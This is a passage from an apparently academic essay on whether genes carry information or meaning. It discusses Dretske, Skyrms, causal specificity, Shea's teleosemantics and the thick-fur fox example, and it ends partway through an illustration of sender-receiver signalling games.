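Shannon's theory measures the amount of information but does not specify its content. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain that content in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his theory, a signal carries the information that p if p has a probability of 1 given the signal and the background conditions, but a lower probability given the conditions alone. The connection must also be lawful, not coincidental. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, whether or not anybody sees it. Similarly, UGA in *Mycoplasma* carries the information that tryptophan comes next. In *E. coli*, where the background conditions include different transfer RNAs and release factors, UGA carries the information that the chain is about to end.

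Dretske required a probability of 1, which seems too strict because ribosomes make a mistake about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 codons. One of his reasons was that a signal that carries two pieces of information should carry both of them together. Suppose we accepted a probability of 99.9% instead. Each codon in a messenger RNA 300 codons long would then carry information about its amino acid, but the probability that all 300 amino acids match the table would be only 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the messenger RNA would not carry information about the whole sequence.

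Dretske could treat the ribosome's errors as failures of the background conditions. On that reading, a codon that a ribosome mistranslates carried no information about its amino acid, rather than false information. Similarly, theatre fog that drifts past a window may make the neighbours falsely believe there is a fire, but the fog carried no information about a fire.

*Genetic Information* (Griffiths 2001) explains that a signal either correlates with a given state of affairs or doesn't, so a correlation can't be false, though a belief can. Something that doesn't exist has no correlations, so no signal could carry information about Poseidon in the correlational sense, although a belief can be about him.

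Stegmann objects to defining an error statistically, as any departure from the usual outcome, because even the most common way of following a cake recipe may be wrong. The cells with the faulty *dnaA* gene raise the same difficulty, since the useless protein was their usual product.

Griffiths uses the drug thalidomide to show how far this kind of information is from what biologists usually mean. Human embryos exposed to thalidomide at the wrong time develop stunted limbs, so in the correlational sense the human genome carries the information "when exposed to thalidomide, grow stunted limbs". Nobody says that the genome contains this instruction, even though evolutionary psychologists readily describe the genome as a program with different branches for different circumstances. Griffiths infers that they reserve the word "program" for outcomes that are in some sense supposed to happen.

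### Skyrms and changes in probability

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms has a theory of content that allows for unreliable signals. For him, the content of a signal is a list that records, for each possible state of the world, how much the signal changes its probability. Each entry is

log₂ [P(state given the signal) / P(state)]

Artiga illustrates this with four equally likely states and a signal that occurs only in the first and third. The signal doubles the probability of those two states from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of +1 bit each, and reduces the probability of the others to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Its content is ⟨1, −∞, 1, −∞⟩. By the same rule, under the assumptions of the codon calculation, CUA raises the probability of leucine from 6/64 to 1, an increase of 3.4 bits, and rules out everything else.

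This theory also explains how a signal can mislead. Suppose a snake is near a troop of monkeys on one occasion in 16, and an alarm call raises that probability to a half. The content of the call is then +3 bits for "snake" and about −0.9 bits for "no snake". If a monkey calls at the sight of a stick, the others run for no reason. They were unlucky, but the content of the call is still accurate, because the probability of a snake given a call is still a half.

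Artiga describes Jonathan Birch's attempt to explain how a signal can be false. Birch compares the actual use of a signal with the nearest stable arrangement in which every state has its own signal. In that arrangement the call would occur only when there was a snake, so its content is "snake", and a call at a stick is false. This is the right result, but it depends on using the idealised arrangement as the standard for the actual one, and a purely correlational theory has no obvious way to justify that.

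Skyrms's approach has a clearer result on the question of minds. He and others study simple games in which one player observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and another acts on it. In the simplest case there are two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, and both players gain when the action suits the state. Players that start without a working signalling system drift towards one, and they need no intelligence to do so. If one state is much more common than the other, the sender can end up sending the same signal every time.

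### The parity objection

*Developmental systems theory*, the tradition of Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, treats genes as one of many resources an organism needs to develop. Its proponents object that if genetic information is only correlation, genes are not special, because other resources carry information in the same sense. Griffiths and Gray call this claim about other resources *parity*.

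A crocodile's sex depends on the temperature of the nest. Eggs develop into males at intermediate temperatures and females at extreme ones. If half the eggs in a sample are at intermediate temperatures and half at extremes, the temperature carries one bit of information about sex. Crocodiles have no sex chromosomes, so their genes carry none. John Maynard Smith conceded that the environment can carry information in this sense, as genes do. A gene that causes a form of dwarfism carries information about the adult, but so does a baby's food supply, because a malnourished baby will be underweight.

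Shannon's theory allows source and channel to change places, so it does not require us to treat genes as the source of the information and temperature as only part of the channel. A football fan watching television treats the broadcast as the signal and a faulty aerial as interference. Broadcasters used to transmit a fixed picture, called a test card, so that engineers could do the opposite and learn about the aerial and the set. Likewise, differences between animals carry information about their genes if we hold the environment constant, and about the environment if we hold the genes constant. Griffiths concludes that an observer imposes the distinction between source and channel.

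Parity also bears on his worry that talk of genetic information leads people to expect a trait to appear in every environment. An instruction seems to be for a particular effect even when it fails to produce it. A heap of rotting vegetation at a certain temperature has no connection with maleness outside a crocodile's nest, yet people think of a "gay gene" as an instruction to be gay even when its carrier is straight.

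The objection shows that genes and temperature carry information in the same sense, but not that they carry the same amount. A nest whose temperature affects only an embryo's sex supplies at most one bit, whereas a gene can specify the order of hundreds of amino acids.

### Crick's definition and causal specificity

Francis Crick had something like this difference in mind when he defined genetic information in a London lecture in September 1957. According to Cobb's *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* (2017), Crick said that protein synthesis involves a flow of information as well as flows of matter and energy, and defined this information as "the determination of a sequence of units". In the version printed in 1958, he called it the precise determination of sequence.

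Crick used the definition to state what he called the central dogma, that information cannot get out again once it has passed into a protein. This would be false of mutual information, since a protein's sequence is enough to recover an average of 4.22 of the six bits in each codon. But no known mechanism in a cell uses the order of a protein's amino acids to determine the order of bases in DNA. Crick's claim was about causation, not inference. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, quote letters from 1998 in which he called the word "information" "merely a convenient shorthand for the underlying causal effect".

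To make this idea measurable, Griffiths and his colleagues drew on the American philosopher James Woodward, who calls a cause *specific* if one can use it to control its effect in fine detail. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, compares a dimmer, which can set a lamp to many levels, with a switch that only turns it on and off. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose to measure specificity as the mutual information between *interventions* on a cause C and its effect E:

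SPEC = I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

The hat on the C means that something sets the cause from outside, instead of letting it vary with everything else. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so the needle's specificity for storms is zero. Setting the cause from outside also removes the symmetry between cause and effect. If we replace a codon with one chosen at random from the 64, our choice carries 4.22 bits about the amino acid that the ribosome adds. If we chemically alter an amino acid in a finished protein, the codon does not change, so our choice carries no information about it.

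An intervention doesn't require a person, since a mutation can also set the cause. But someone has to decide how much variation to count, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. One example is the fruit fly gene *Dscam*. Cells can keep or cut out many sections of its RNA before translation, a process called *alternative splicing*, which lets them make 38,016 different messenger RNAs from this one gene. Griffiths and colleagues compared the specificity of DNA and splicing, assuming that all variants are equally common.

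| Case | Specificity of DNA (bits) | Specificity of splicing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *Dscam* in the neurons of one fly | 0 | log₂ 38,016 ≈ 15.2 |
| The two human counterparts of *Dscam*, with three variants each | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 |
| About 100 vertebrate genes for cell adhesion, with about 150 variants each | log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 | log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2 |

DNA scores zero in the fly because all the neurons have the same DNA, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that molecules that control splicing also have information in Crick's sense, as do environmental signals that cause those molecules to act.

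Weber replies that this comparison counts only the DNA variation that happens to exist among a fly's neurons, when biologists also care about variants that could easily arise. He takes an average-sized protein of 333 amino acids and lets mutations replace any two of them. There are 333 × 332 ÷ 2 = 55,278 pairs of positions and 20 × 20 = 400 ways to fill each pair, which gives

log₂(55,278 × 400) ≈ 24.4 bits.

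This figure is somewhat generous, because a single base change cannot turn a codon into any other codon. CUA, for example, can become codons for only five other amino acids. If that were typical, the figure would be log₂(55,278 × 25) ≈ 20.4 bits, still more than the 15.2 bits for *Dscam* splicing. If one allows every possible sequence of 333 amino acids, the specificity of DNA rises to about 1,440 bits. Weber argues that the specificity of splicing could not rise in the same way, because altered splicing enzymes would mostly fail to find any place to cut.

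Weber's argument depends on which interventions count. If we could change the cell's transfer RNAs after every step of the ribosome, we would control the protein as finely as if we rewrote the messenger RNA. Weber excludes this because he counts only *biologically normal* interventions, which natural processes could produce with a reasonable probability and which leave the rest of the organism functioning normally. This sensibly separates the message from the machinery that translates it. But whether an organism is functioning normally is not a fact about correlations, or even about causes, since a dying cell obeys the same causal laws as a healthy one.

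### The transmission sense

In *The transmission sense of information*, Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008) argue that philosophers have used Shannon's theory only to measure correlations and forgotten the problem it was meant to solve, which is how to package a message for transport. In their *transmission sense*, an object conveys information if its function is to reduce, through its sequence, the uncertainty of an agent that observes it. The agent need not have a mind. In biology, the message passes from parent to offspring, so the theory concerns how a genome reaches the next generation, not how it produces a limb.

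This gives them an answer to the parity objection. Parents pass on their genes to their offspring, but not the temperature of the air. DNA is also well suited to storage and transport because it is stable, easy to copy and compact. So on their view natural selection, not the observer, separates the source from the channel, because it acts on heritable differences. Some of the chemical tags that cells attach to DNA also count as information, since they too pass between generations.

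Other cases are less clear. Griffiths describes how a young fire ant queen's body and the kind of colony she founds depend on chemical signals in the nest where she grew up. Researchers who moved eggs between colonies found that the queens reproduced the culture of the nest that raised them. Bergstrom and Rosvall would ask whether the main function of those signals is to store and transmit information, and how much they can transmit, which is a few bits if they distinguish only a few types of nest.

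They also answer Godfrey-Smith, who argued that a world of protein genes without a code would look much like ours. Samuel Morse gave the shortest signals to the most common letters. He could do this only because no letter was tied to a particular signal. Similarly, because transfer RNAs pair codons with amino acids, a cell can evolve a code that limits the damage from errors. Protein genes would not have this freedom, so the accuracy of inheritance would depend entirely on the chemistry of copying.

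Their reply to the symmetry of mutual information is less convincing. They appeal to the *data processing inequality*, a theorem about chains in which each item depends only on the one before. If Peter sees the state of the world and sends Paul a signal about it, the signal cannot carry more information about the world than Peter's observation does. But the theorem also holds if we read the chain backwards: the world cannot carry more information about the signal than Peter's observation does. The direction comes from our interest in the world rather than in Paul. In the cell, the direction has to come from the word "function" in their definition.

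They do establish that one can measure how much information something transmits without knowing what that information means. They cite an experiment in which researchers showed a fly moving patterns and recorded from a single neuron in its visual system. The researchers measured how much the neuron's activity varied overall and subtracted the variation that remained when they replayed the same pattern. The neuron transmitted about 80 bits per second, although nobody knew which features of the movement it was encoding.

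None of these measures needs a mind to give DNA its information, so they would apply even to a bacterium that nobody had ever seen. But they give no reason to call the loss of a base from *dnaA* an error. Each codon in the shortened gene carries as much information about its amino acid as before, and the gene determines the sequence of its useless protein as precisely as the original determined that of the working one. Bergstrom and Rosvall could say that transmission fails whenever a daughter cell's sequence differs from its parent's. But that test counts a beneficial mutation as a failure just as it does a fatal one, and it depends on their assumption that DNA is *for* passing on its sequence.

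## Information as evolved function

If DNA is *for* passing on its sequence, it has a function that it can fail to perform, whereas a correlation cannot fail in a comparable way. Several philosophers have tried to use this difference to explain meaning. On their theories, known as *teleosemantics*, what a sign means depends on the functions of the things that produce or use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Most of them wanted to explain beliefs, perceptions and language, but the basic terms of their theories do not refer to minds, so one can try applying the theories to genes.

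### Functions and failure

*Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts two accounts of function in biology. On the *causal role* account, a function is any part that a thing plays in a larger system. On the *selected effects* account, only the effects that selection favoured count as functions. Millikan calls these *proper functions*. Roughly, a trait has the proper function of doing something if earlier copies of the trait did it and this helps to explain why the trait exists now.

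Searle's example of the heart shows the difference between a function and a mere effect. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts, while the thumping noise did not affect how many offspring they had. Pumping, not thumping, is therefore the heart's proper function. A heart in cardiac arrest fails at its function, although its muscle fibres still follow the laws of chemistry.

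A trait can have a function that it fails to perform most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilisation is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today. Stegmann's objection to statistical definitions of error, that the most common way of following a recipe may be the wrong one, therefore doesn't apply to proper function.

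Searle made the heart's function depend on what we value. On the selected effects account, though, pumping would still explain why animals have hearts even if everybody came to value thumping above all else. Searle can answer that "failure" hints at disapproval, which no history can justify. A defender of proper functions can give up the disapproval and keep the contrast between what a trait does now and what its ancestors did that got them copied. But a biological error is then a weaker kind of error than a mistake in a school exercise book, because it implies no disapproval.

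By this modest standard, the loss of a base from *dnaA* was an error and the harmless changes elsewhere in the genome were not, regardless of the sequence in the Venter team's files. The gene exists because bacteria in which it worked left descendants, and the shortened version could not do what its ancestors did.

This gives us failure, though not yet meaning. A heart in cardiac arrest has not misrepresented anything.

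### Producer, sign and consumer

Millikan's theory of signs adds two mechanisms that evolved to cooperate, a *producer* that makes the sign and a *consumer* that acts on it. Papineau explains this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey runs into a tree when it hears the leopard call, looks up when it hears the eagle call and looks down when it hears the snake call. The caller is the producer, the call is the sign and the listener is the consumer.

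To find out what the eagle call means, we start with what the listener does, which is look up. We then ask what this behaviour is for, which is escaping capture. The content of the call is the condition that has to hold for looking up to have that result. Looking up doesn't help against a snake in the grass, but it does help if there is an eagle overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle overhead.

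The call's meaning doesn't depend on what sets it off. Papineau imagines vervets so cautious that most of their eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up benefited the monkeys only on the rare occasions when there was one. A call at a cloud is therefore false by a standard that comes from the monkeys' own ancestry. On Skyrms's theory such a call is merely unlucky, and Birch can call it false only by comparing the monkeys with an idealised arrangement.

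The scheme also challenges the premise that only a mind can assign meanings. If a sign meant something only when somebody interpreted it by having a thought, that thought would need a further thought to give it meaning, and so on without end. Papineau stops the regress by treating interpretation as a way of acting. A monkey interprets the call as a sign of an eagle when it does what would be appropriate if there were one, whether or not it thinks anything. He adds that the producer and consumer can be parts of a single animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles.

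Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny (2016) distinguish two kinds of content. An *indicative* sign, which can be true or false, helps its consumer do its job only if some state of affairs already holds. An *imperative* sign, which can be obeyed or disobeyed, works by getting the consumer to bring about a state of affairs.

### Natural selection as the coder

John Maynard Smith did more than any other biologist to bring this way of thinking into the debate about genes. *The Concept of Information in Biology* (Maynard Smith, 2000) compares a rain cloud with a weather forecast. We can learn from either that it is going to rain, but only the forecast has the form it does because it provides that information. Maynard Smith says that information in biology is like the forecast, and that the word therefore "implies intentionality".

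Maynard Smith points out that a stretch of DNA has its sequence because of the protein it specifies. The "because" refers to the past, when many sequences arose by mutation and cells went on copying the ones whose proteins helped their bearers survive. Critics had objected that a chemical system cannot carry messages because it contains no coder, like the person in a telegraph office who turns a meaning into dots and dashes. Maynard Smith answers that in biology "the coder is natural selection".

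He supports this with a board game, Fox and Geese, in which four geese try to corner a fox. An engineer invents rules of thumb for the geese, such as keeping in line and leaving no gaps, and uses a string of 0s and 1s to set the weight of each rule. She starts with random strings, keeps those that produce the best play, copies them with random changes and repeats this until she has a string that beats any fox. If she had written the winning string herself, everybody would agree that it carried her instructions. Since nobody could tell a written string from a bred one, Maynard Smith concludes that the bred string carries instructions too.

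Weber (2005), in *Genes, Causation and Intentionality*, objects that the engineer still wrote the selection procedure, so the bred string is a program because of her, whereas nobody wrote the rules of natural selection. This is a good objection to the game. The argument is also weak because two indistinguishable things can differ in meaning, as the internal state of Dennett's vending machine did in the United States and Panama. But Maynard Smith doesn't need the game. The contrast between cloud and forecast depends on whether a thing exists because of its effects, and a gene can exist because of its effects without any engineer.

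A heart also has an evolved function, but nobody thinks it carries a message about blood. Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny make the same point about legs, which are for walking but do not represent walking. To exclude such cases, Maynard Smith requires an *evolved receiver*, a structure that selection has shaped to respond to the signal. The enzyme that digests lactose acts on lactose because the two fit together, but lactose did not evolve to respond to the enzyme. The lac repressor acts on a stretch of DNA that did evolve to bind it. Maynard Smith concludes that genes and regulatory proteins carry information but enzymes don't. By this test a heart doesn't either, because it moves blood by pushing it, and nothing in the blood evolved to treat different kinds of push as cues for different responses.

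Maynard Smith's most striking example of a receiver is a 1995 experiment with *eyeless*, a gene mice need to grow eyes. Biologists put the mouse gene into fruit flies and activated it in a developing leg, where an eye grew. It was a fly's compound eye, because the mouse gene only switched on the fly's own genes for making eyes. He takes the gene to signal "make an eye here", which it can do because the fly's genes have sequences that respond to it.

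Weber explains why even a function combined with a correlation is not enough for representation. A chameleon's skin may have the function of turning brown exactly when its surroundings are brown. If that made the skin a representation of brown surroundings, it would be hard to deny that the skin also represents the presence of predators that hunt by colour. Followers of Millikan therefore require that the sign control a second mechanism and match that mechanism's operation to some condition in the environment. A frog's visual system does this when it makes the frog snap at flies.

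### DNA as an inheritance system

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed the most detailed theory of this kind for genes, first in *Representation in the genome and in other inheritance systems* (2007) and later in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (2013). He begins with the function of DNA as a whole. His theory requires that selection shaped DNA to pass on traits, not just that DNA happens to make offspring resemble their parents.

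DNA may have arisen by luck, so Shea looks for evidence that selection has since improved it as a means of inheritance. Cells have enzymes that proofread new DNA and repair damage. Single-celled organisms have these enzymes too, so the enzymes cannot have evolved only to keep the cells of one body alike. Shea also cites the codon table's tolerance of errors. If he is right, DNA is an *inheritance system*. He thinks some chemical tags on DNA and some forms of human imitation may be inheritance systems too. He thus grants that some causes of development other than genes have content, but denies that all of them do.

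Shea then identifies the consumer as an organism's whole development, from transcription and translation through protein folding to the finished trait. The producer is an episode of natural selection spread over many generations. He compares the arrangement to cable television, where one signal travels down a street and each house has its own decoder. Critics doubt that natural selection is the sort of thing that can send a message.

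Finally, he gives four conditions that a sign must meet to have indicative content. The table applies them to Shea's example of the honeybee's dance and to an imaginary gene variant that gives foxes thick fur.

| Condition | Bee dance of three vertical waggles | Thick-fur variant |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer responds to a range of signs with a range of outputs, each with its own evolved function | Other bees fly different distances in different directions | Development produces different coats from different variants |
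| The sign makes some state of affairs more probable | Nectar 250 metres away towards the sun | A cold climate |
| That correlation helps to explain why the system exists | Bees that followed such dances found food | Cold made the variant common |
| The output succeeded in the past because that state of affairs held | The flight ended at nectar | The fur kept foxes warm |

The last condition narrows the dance's content. Many things had to be true for the flight to benefit the bees, including that nectar is nourishing, but only the nectar's distance and direction are specific to this dance.

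### Thick fur in a warm climate

Suppose a fox on a cold plateau is born with a mutation that thickens its fur. The thick fur reduces heat loss in winter, so foxes with the mutation leave more cubs, and after many generations nearly all the foxes on the plateau have it. In a warm valley nearby, thick fur makes foxes overheat, and selection keeps the mutation rare.

This process creates a correlation between the variant and the climate. Say that equal numbers of foxes live in the two places, and that 90% of plateau foxes and 10% of valley foxes carry the variant. If we pick a fox at random, the probability that it comes from the cold plateau is 1/2. If we then find that it has the variant, the probability rises to

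(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

So far this is only correlational information, which cannot be false, but the rest of Shea's account adds content that can be. Development responds to the variant by growing thick fur, and in the past this succeeded because the climate was cold. The variant therefore *represents* that the climate is cold. It also *instructs* development to grow thick fur, which is a kind of imperative content that Shea adds alongside his four conditions.

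Now some of the plateau foxes move down to the valley and take the variant with them. Their cubs grow thick fur and suffer in the heat. Development has followed the variant's instruction, but what the variant represents is false. On the plateau, what the variant represents can be true while the instruction is not carried out, if a cub is too ill or badly fed to grow a proper coat.

| Where the cub grows up | Its coat | "The climate is cold" | "Grow thick fur" |
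|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plateau | Thick | True | Obeyed |
| Cold plateau | Thin, because of illness | True | Disobeyed |
| Warm valley | Thick | False | Obeyed |
| Warm valley | Thin, because of illness | False | Disobeyed |

In its fur at least, the last cub is well suited to the valley, but only because two mistakes have cancelled out.

If every fox moved to the valley, the variant would no longer correlate with a cold climate. The second condition must therefore refer to the correlation that held during selection, or the variant's content would be missing and not false. The content also can't stay false forever. Selection may remove the variant from the valley, or thick fur may protect foxes from thorns, in which case the variant would come to represent thorns. The theory does not specify the generation in which the new content would replace the old.

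The variant's content also depends on how it became common. If it had spread by chance in a small population, or because it sat beside a useful variant on the chromosome, it would have no content, even though it would still be the reason some foxes had thicker fur than others. Shea accepts this consequence. On his view, what a gene represents depends on what selection favoured it for, and a strong influence on a trait is not enough.

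Shea's real example is the ostrich, which hatches with calluses in two places where its skin will rub against the ground. Calluses normally form in response to friction, but an embryo in its egg cannot detect where the friction will be. The biologist Conrad Waddington suggested in 1942 that selection had favoured genes that set off the same process in the embryo. If so, those genes represent that the skin will rub in these places, and they instruct development to make calluses there.

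People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene have some protection against malaria, and those with two copies develop a serious disease. Griffiths notes that on the teleosemantic view this variant carries information about malaria resistance, because selection favoured it for that effect. On Shea's account, then, the variant's content is false in somebody whose ancestors left a malarial region long ago for a place without malaria. The illness that two copies reliably cause is not part of that content.

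### Proline without a history

Griffiths argues that evolved function doesn't explain the genetic code. The codon CCC specifies proline even in junk DNA that selection never shaped. It would also specify proline if a careless biotechnologist had inserted it thinking it meant leucine. So a codon can specify an amino acid without selection or anyone's intention. One might answer that a CCC in junk DNA takes over the function that CCC has elsewhere. Griffiths replies that not every pairing of codon and amino acid is an adaptation, since some may be left over from a chemical attraction between early RNAs and amino acids. The codon table will remain correct whatever biologists discover about those origins, because it records which amino acid each codon causes to be added to a protein.

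He is right about the codon table, but Shea does not set out to explain it. On Shea's account, DNA that selection never shaped has no content, and he regards this as a merit even though it conflicts with some ordinary talk of genetic coding. The drawback is that the genetic code and what genes represent become almost separate subjects. CCC can code for proline in a gene that represents nothing, and in Godfrey-Smith's imagined world without a code, a gene made of protein that produces thick fur could represent cold.

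Proper function still bears on translation, because the machinery of translation has functions even where the DNA has none. Whatever first matched CCC with proline, a transfer RNA that brought another amino acid to CCC would now spoil a large share of the cell's proteins. Maynard Smith notes that some mutations are lethal for this reason. Delivering proline is thus part of why these transfer RNAs have persisted, and one that delivers something else has failed to perform its function, even when the codon comes from junk DNA.

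Likewise, in the 1962 experiment, the transfer RNA that delivered alanine had ancestors that natural selection preserved because they delivered cysteine. It therefore failed at its proper function, and in that sense alanine was the wrong amino acid.

### New mutations and Swampman

A second difficulty is whether content affects development. Stotz and Griffiths compare two organisms with the same gene variant, one that inherited it from a long line of ancestors and one that has it as a new mutation. Only the inherited variant has a selective history, so on the teleosemantic account only that variant has content. But both organisms develop in the same way. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that teleosemantic information is "causally inert". They also object that, on this account, a new trait must begin to evolve before there is genetic information about it, whereas biologists usually suppose that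 the information must come first.

Suppose two fox cubs on the plateau both have the thick-fur variant, one by inheritance and one by mutation. Their hair follicles work alike, and talk of content adds nothing to the account of how the hair grows. Shea, however, mainly wants to explain why the coat suits the climate. The first cub's coat suits it because earlier foxes with the variant survived the cold, while the second cub's does so by luck. He grants that facts about selection can always replace an explanation in terms of content, and claims only that content is useful for seeing certain patterns.

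Shea's best evidence comes from species that can develop in more than one way. In some aphids, females grow wings in response to signs that their host plant is declining, while wing growth in males depends on a genetic difference. He describes models by Olof Leimar and colleagues in which development can evolve to rely on an environmental cue, a genetic cue or both, depending on how reliable each is. Strong selection makes the genetic cue more reliable, and an influx of genes from places with different conditions makes it less so. Shea argues that we can understand this process only if we treat the gene and the environmental cue as rival sources of information. That seems right, but a cue needs only correlation to be reliable, and the models would work just as well if genes had no contents that could be false.

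Stotz and Griffiths suggest a compromise. Removing the history from Shea's conditions leaves what Griffiths calls *adaptive information*, which exists whenever a cause of development correlates with the environment in a way that improves fitness now. The mutant cub's variant could have this kind of information. They consider both kinds useful, just as biologists need one word for a trait that helps today and another for a trait that exists because it helped in the past. But adaptive information cannot account for error as the historical kind can. In the valley, the thick-fur variant no longer improves fitness, so it has no adaptive information about the cold, true or false. Historical content can be false because it depends on past selection, which is also why it plays no causal role in the growth of hair.

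The American philosopher Donald Davidson devised a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks off and appears to talk about philosophy. Since he has no evolutionary history, none of his states has a proper function, and on a teleosemantic theory none of them carries any information. Artiga reports that many philosophers find this hard to accept.

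The lightning might equally have made a bacterium with DNA identical to that of *Mycoplasma*. It would make proteins and divide, and UGA would add tryptophan. According to teleosemantics, though, its genes would have no content, and if it lost a base from *dnaA* and died, nothing in it would have failed to do its job. Defenders of the theory accept such results, just as a mark made by the wind in the sand isn't a footprint, even if it has the exact outline of a foot. The result is easier to accept for a bacterium than for a man who seems to be telling us about his childhood. It would also soon stop applying to the bacterium's descendants, because selection among them would begin to give their genes functions.

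Chemists made the DNA of the Venter team's JCVI-syn1.0, but its genes have an evolutionary history, unlike those of a hypothetical "swamp bacterium" assembled by chance. The team used a computer to copy the sequence of *dnaA* from one cell to another, and the sequence is in the new cell because it worked in the old ones. The watermarks that the team added to the genome have no such history.

### Proteins or traits

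Suppose the thick-fur variant changes one amino acid in a protein that normally stops hairs from growing. Each hair then grows for longer, which thickens the coat and keeps the fox warm. If foxes with the variant survived because of all these effects, which one does the variant carry instructions for?

Shea's answer is the trait, here thick fur. He argues that the length of the causal route from a gene to its effect makes no difference to natural selection, provided that offspring inherited the effect in the environments where selection took place. He would even include effects outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. Godfrey-Smith would include nothing beyond the order of amino acids.

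Papineau's treatment of functions gives some support to the narrower answer. The heart pumps, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive, and all three are functions of the heart. Papineau calls the most immediate one its *specific* function, because if oxygen fails to circulate, the lungs may be at fault. By this rule, a gene's specific function is to determine a sequence in RNA or protein, and the gene has performed this function perfectly even in a fox that lacks thick fur because of illness. But a gene for a protein sequence need not represent anything about the climate. Shea's view keeps the link to the environment, but only by treating all of development as a single consumer.

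Godfrey-Smith, whom Shea quotes, calls that step "adventurous" and asks whether there is any reason to believe in such a consumer apart from the contents it lets us ascribe. Shea replies that biologists readily say a water flea uses information when it detects traces of predators and grows armour, and that an ostrich embryo does the same sort of thing when it responds to its genes. *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* rejects the comparison and argues that no reading in Shea's sense takes place during development.

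### Genes that meet no condition

Weber thinks that most genes would lack intentional content even if a theory like Millikan's were true. He agrees that the lac system meets the theory's requirements, since the repressor's function is to match the cell's production of enzymes to the sugar available. But many genes are always active, whatever the environment, and others specify proteins that only hold the cell together. These genes do not control a second mechanism to match it to the environment. Since biologists say that *all* genes carry genetic information, Weber concludes that teleosemantics cannot be an analysis of what they mean by this. He warns that if we drop this requirement, intentionality will turn up everywhere, and even a faster heartbeat will represent many things.

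Shea can account for the thick-fur variant, which is active whatever the weather. On his account, the matching took place over generations, and development is the second mechanism. It is harder to see how he can account for constantly active genes, called *housekeeping genes*. On his definition, a sign carries information about a condition only if it makes that condition more probable. A gene that every cell in a lineage has always needed, under all conditions, doesn't make any condition more probable, because a probability of 1 cannot rise.

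The gene *dnaA* is of this kind, since *Mycoplasma* needs to copy its chromosome wherever it lives. When the gene loses a base, it clearly fails, but it is not clear that it represented anything that could be false. One could still call it an instruction to make a certain protein, but would then have to explain why a heart, which also has an effect it is supposed to produce, is not an instruction. If the reason is that a ribosome responds systematically to the gene, then the gene is an instruction for the protein and nothing beyond it.

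Weber's remaining objection is that philosophers introduced the word "intentionality" for the way mental states are directed at things, so anyone who applies it to genes has to show that genes are directed at things in the same way. He suspects that Millikan's followers rely on examples with brains because they tacitly require a nervous system. Their definitions do not require one, however, and the lac system satisfies those definitions. One can still fairly ask how much of the directedness of thought a molecule has.

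### Content without thought

There is a good case, then, that some genes have content that no mind assigned. If foxes had lived on the plateau before there were any people, the thick-fur variant would have become common for the same reason, and it would have been just as false in the valley. If Shea is right, the facts about selection make it literally true that the variant represents cold, whereas Searle's lawn is only metaphorically thirsty. Whether selection has any meaning of its own to give, as a vending machine's engineers do, is a separate question.

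This content is much thinner than that of a belief, which can be about something that never existed, such as Poseidon. The variant can represent a cold climate that is no longer there, which a mere correlation cannot do, but only because it was once cold where the foxes lived and selection favoured the variant for that reason.

Rosenberg's point about genes that code for proteins also applies to traits. Thick fur kept foxes warm in the cold however we describe the cold, so the variant does not represent the cold under one description rather than another. McGinn, in *The Symbolic Gene*, suggests that if genes have intentionality, we might credit them with a kind of unconscious mind. Yet the thick-fur variant does not respond to evidence or combine with other contents to yield a conclusion, as a person's beliefs do. A person who moves to the valley soon stops believing the climate is cold.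 The foxes may look for shade, but they keep the variant, and the population loses it only if foxes with thinner fur leave more cubs for many generations.

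## Who or what reads a gene

An ordinary message needs someone to send it and someone to understand it. A cell contains neither, so we need to ask what senders and receivers do and whether anything in a cell does it. In Millikan's theory, every sign has a producer and a consumer. For genes, Shea identifies natural selection as the producer and the organism's whole development as the consumer, but critics doubt both choices.

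### Signals without intelligence

David Lewis analysed signals in the 1969 book in which he defined convention, using the example of Paul Revere, who wanted a lantern code to warn the American rebels when the British army left Boston. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020) describes the model. The sexton of a Boston church could see the troops but not organise the defence, while Revere could act but not see the troops. The sexton's rule paired what he saw with a signal: one lantern if the British came by land, two if they came by sea. Revere's rule paired each signal with a way of preparing. Godfrey-Smith, in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, calls this a division of labour, in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver as the sender's hands.

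The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it. Once they share a code, neither can do better by changing only his own rule, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Lewis thought that anyone who knows both rules and the reasons for them knows everything about what the lanterns mean. But he assumed that sender and receiver are rational, want the same result and know a good deal about each other.

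Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection, and a simple example shows why this works. Suppose some simple organisms inherit a rule for sending signals, either the lantern code or its reverse, and others inherit a response that suits one of the two. At first 60% of senders use the code and receivers are evenly divided. Receivers suited to the code then act correctly 60% of the time, and the others 40%. If organisms leave offspring in proportion to their success, 60% of the next generation of receivers will suit the code. Senders that use the code then do better too, so each group's shift toward the code favors the same shift in the other.

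| Generation | Senders using the code | Receivers suited to it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
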